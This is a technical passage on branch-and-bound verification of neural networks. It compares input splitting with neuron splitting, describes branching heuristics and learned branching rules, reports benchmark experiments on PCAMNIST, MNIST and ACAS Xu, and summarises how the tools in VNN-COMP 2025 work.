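A rule that ignores the specification chooses the same neuron for every specification. Polarity, one of the rules in the verifier Marabou, favors a neuron whose range is balanced around zero, so it would choose ReLU(2x₁), with range [−2, 2], for both specifications.

BaBSR scores all neurons with one backward pass through the network, however many there are, while smart branching on inputs needs two quick bounds for every input. BaBSR needs less computation because its score is an approximation that ignores how a split changes the terms for other neurons. Bunel and colleagues found that this approximation works badly when neurons in the same layer are highly correlated, and that splits in sparse convolutional layers are often ineffective. BaBSR therefore splits neurons in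 such convolutional layers only when the other scores are small.

### From Neurify to learned rules

Early tools had little guidance on which neuron to split. Planet had no rule for prioritising neurons, and Reluplex split a neuron only after repeatedly failing to make its input and output consistent. ReluVal used gradients to score inputs, and its successor, Neurify, used them to score unstable neurons instead. The DeepSplit rule was developed later for the tool VeriNet, and Zhang and colleagues adopted it in Oliva.

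MN-BaB, the verifier from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), splits only on neurons and uses relaxations that cover several neurons jointly. A joint relaxation can make some splits unnecessary. In the averaging network, it could include the constraint that the two neurons always have equal outputs, which proves y = 0 without splitting.

Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose the splits by reinforcement learning. The program first imitates existing rules and then improves by trial and error. After each split, it receives a penalty equal to

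splits actually made below this one / splits in a complete tree below this one

A split adds almost no computation if both branches close soon afterward. One program, trained on about 5% of the queries in each of two ACAS Xu test sets, solved more of the remaining queries than the fixed rules in Marabou and reduced the average time by 5.88% to 56.20%. Training took about two hours, so it makes sense only when there are many queries about the same network. ACAS Xu has just five inputs, so these results don't show how well the method would work on images.

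Some specifications compare two runs of a network. Global robustness, for example, requires the outputs for any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to differ by at most δ. This doubles the number of free inputs, to 1,568 for an MNIST image. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the difference between the same neuron's weighted sums in the two runs and split the problem into one case where it is negative and one where it is positive. If the difference ranges equally far in both directions, this halves the area of the relaxation. In tests on 817 problems, their tool beat methods that split individual neurons. But fixing the sign of the difference doesn't make the two ReLUs linear, so the method loses the guarantee of eventually reaching an exact answer.

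### Experiments with more inputs

Bunel and colleagues built the PCAMNIST networks partly to test the effect of the number of inputs. Each network receives the first k principal components of a digit image, which are the k weighted sums of pixels that capture the most variation between images, and predicts whether the digit is odd or even. They varied k over 5, 10, 25, 100, 500 and 784 and kept everything else the same, with four layers of 25 neurons and a property that holds by a margin of 1,000.

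Almost every method took longer on problems with more inputs, including the methods that split on neurons, even though all six networks have the same number of hidden neurons. This is probably because varying more inputs gives each neuron a wider range, which makes more neurons unstable. There is only one network for each value of k, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but can't measure it precisely. In *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, an early version of the same work, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) report that no method solved more than about half of the 27 problems, with a limit of two hours each.

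Two convolutional networks for MNIST provide a more direct test, since all 784 pixels can vary. The smaller network has 1,226 hidden neurons and the larger has 4,804. As a baseline, Bunel and colleagues used MIPplanet, which represents each neuron's state by a variable that is 0 or 1 and passes the whole problem to the commercial solver Gurobi. They first gave each method 100 seconds on easy problems, meaning those that MIPplanet could solve in that time:

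| Method | What it splits | Result on the easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Smart branching | Inputs | Solved some, but far fewer than MIPplanet |
| Reluplex, Planet, Neurify, reluBaB | Neurons | Solved none |
| BaBSR | Neurons | Better than MIPplanet |

The best method split on neurons, but smart branching on inputs beat four other methods that also split on neurons, so neuron splitting alone is not enough to outperform it.

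The amount of computation per subproblem explains at least one of the failures. The program reluBaB solves up to two linear programs to bound each hidden neuron. On the smaller network that could mean 2,452 linear programs at about 0.17 seconds each, or nearly seven minutes, so reluBaB probably could not finish a single subproblem in 100 seconds. BaBSR uses quick bounds for the hidden neurons and solves a linear program only for the output.

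With an hour per problem, BaBSR beat MIPplanet throughout on the larger network. On the smaller one, it was much faster on easy problems but slightly worse on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become less accurate after many splits. This weakness may not have shown on the larger network, where each linear program took over five seconds, so BaBSR could make far fewer splits in the hour.

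The results differ for networks with five or six inputs. On ACAS Xu, splitting the widest input did about as well as reluBaB, which splits on the first unstable neuron it finds. Both solve linear programs for their bounds, and reluBaB was slightly faster per subproblem, at 1.69 seconds. Adding smart branching put input splitting well ahead of reluBaB. On 500 collision-prediction problems with six inputs, most methods finished within about 10 seconds, while reluBaB was much slower.

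A small number of inputs doesn't guarantee this, as the earlier networks with highly correlated neurons show. Bunel and colleagues built each one by subtracting a random network from an identical copy of itself and adding a constant. These networks are larger versions of ReLU(s) − ReLU(s), with the same margin at every input.

### Keeping the number of free inputs small

Inputs that stay fixed don't add to the partition. In the earlier digit experiment, only nine of 400 pixels varied. Some VNN-COMP problems that look much too large for input splitting also have few varying inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 400 to 800 inputs for a set of networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, but their robustness properties let only 2 to 16 inputs vary. Another benchmark uses an image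 classifier with 138 million parameters, and its properties range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528.

Another way to reduce the number of inputs is to describe the images with a few variables. One competition benchmark, cGAN, joins a network that generates pictures of a vehicle to a second network that estimates the vehicle's distance. The generator's inputs are the intended distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so the verifier has only five inputs to partition, even though the pictures have up to 64 × 64 pixels. A similar benchmark for taxiing aircraft has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

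The network may also depend on fewer quantities than it has inputs. If the first hidden layer has 25 neurons, the output depends on the inputs only through 25 weighted sums. A verifier could partition the ranges of those sums instead of 784 pixel ranges. But the sums can't vary independently, so a box around their joint values includes many combinations that no image produces. Cutting the range of one sum at zero is the same as splitting on that neuron. This reduction doesn't help with the convolutional networks above, because even the smaller one has 784 neurons in its first layer.

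A designer can instead make the reduction in inputs part of the system. In the PCAMNIST tests, a network that took 25 principal components as inputs had a test accuracy of 98.69%, compared with 98.64% for the network that took all 784 pixels. A proof for the smaller network can still cover changes to the pixels if the box of components contains every value those changes can produce. When every pixel can move by ε, one component can move by up to √784 × ε, or 28ε. The verifier then has far fewer inputs to split, but each may have a much wider range.

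### Mixed splits and tighter bounds

A verifier can combine input splitting and neuron splitting. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that either kind of split is possible at every step, although it describes neuron splitting as more effective for large networks. CORA, the tool that Koller and colleagues extended with zonotope refinement, now splits inputs and neurons simultaneously.

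A mixed rule needs a score that is comparable for both kinds of split, and the estimated improvement in the output bound is an obvious choice. In the averaging network, a neuron split lowers the bound by 0.5 and a pixel cut lowers it by 0.0003, so the rule would never cut a pixel. On a network with two inputs and thousands of unstable neurons, it might cut inputs instead of splitting neurons.

A verifier can also keep the whole box and replace the bounding method when the first one fails. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, does this in stages:

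1. Run the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and stop if one violates the specification.
2. Compute a fast but loose output bound.
3. If the result is inconclusive, use a less conservative method.
4. If that also fails, compute the exact output set where possible.

Each stage takes more computation than the one before, and on some benchmarks NNV starts at a later stage. This staged approach avoids splitting the input space, but the exact stage is often too slow for larger networks. NNV also has a statistical method for these networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

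### What current tools do

Seven tools appear in the final ranking of VNN-COMP 2025. According to their developers' descriptions, they work as follows:

| Place | Tool | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Splits inputs or neurons |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Searches over neuron states and learns from conflicts |
| 3 | PyRAT | Splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks |
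| 4 | CORA | Splits inputs and neurons |
| 5 | NNV | Moves to tighter bounding methods |
| 6 | nnenum | Uses several levels of approximation, with exact analysis if needed |
| 7 | SobolBox | Searches for violations by sampling, without sound proofs |

Three of the top four tools still include input splitting. The ranking doesn't show how much splitting contributed, because each tool's total combines all the benchmarks and the tools differ in their bounding methods and hardware use.

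The competition had 25 benchmarks. Seven of them never have more than six inputs:

| Benchmark | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 |
| CCTSDB | 2 |
| Safety certificates for control systems (Cersyve) | 2 to 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 5 |
| Stability of neural controllers (lsnc) | 6 |

Four more include both problems this small and much larger ones. The other 14 have at least 22 inputs each, and several have thousands, though only a few inputs vary in some of their properties.

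The developers don't say how many inputs a network can have before their tools stop splitting them. In the clipping tests of Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN splits inputs on ACAS Xu, lsnc and nn4sys. The nn4sys networks have between 1 and 308 inputs, and the largest have far more than the other examples. CORA entered benchmarks with up to 9,408 inputs, but this doesn't show that splitting individual pixels helped there.

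Input splitting has the greatest advantage over neuron splitting when a network has few inputs and many neurons. The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A neuron-splitting verifier could have to handle thousands of unstable neurons in such a network, while an input-splitting verifier can partition the two inputs very finely before the number of boxes becomes a problem. Splitting an input also narrows the ranges of neurons in every layer, whereas fixing the state of a deep neuron may not narrow the ranges in earlier layers. Each half of a split box contains inputs, so the verifier never spends time on a combination of neuron states that no input can produce.
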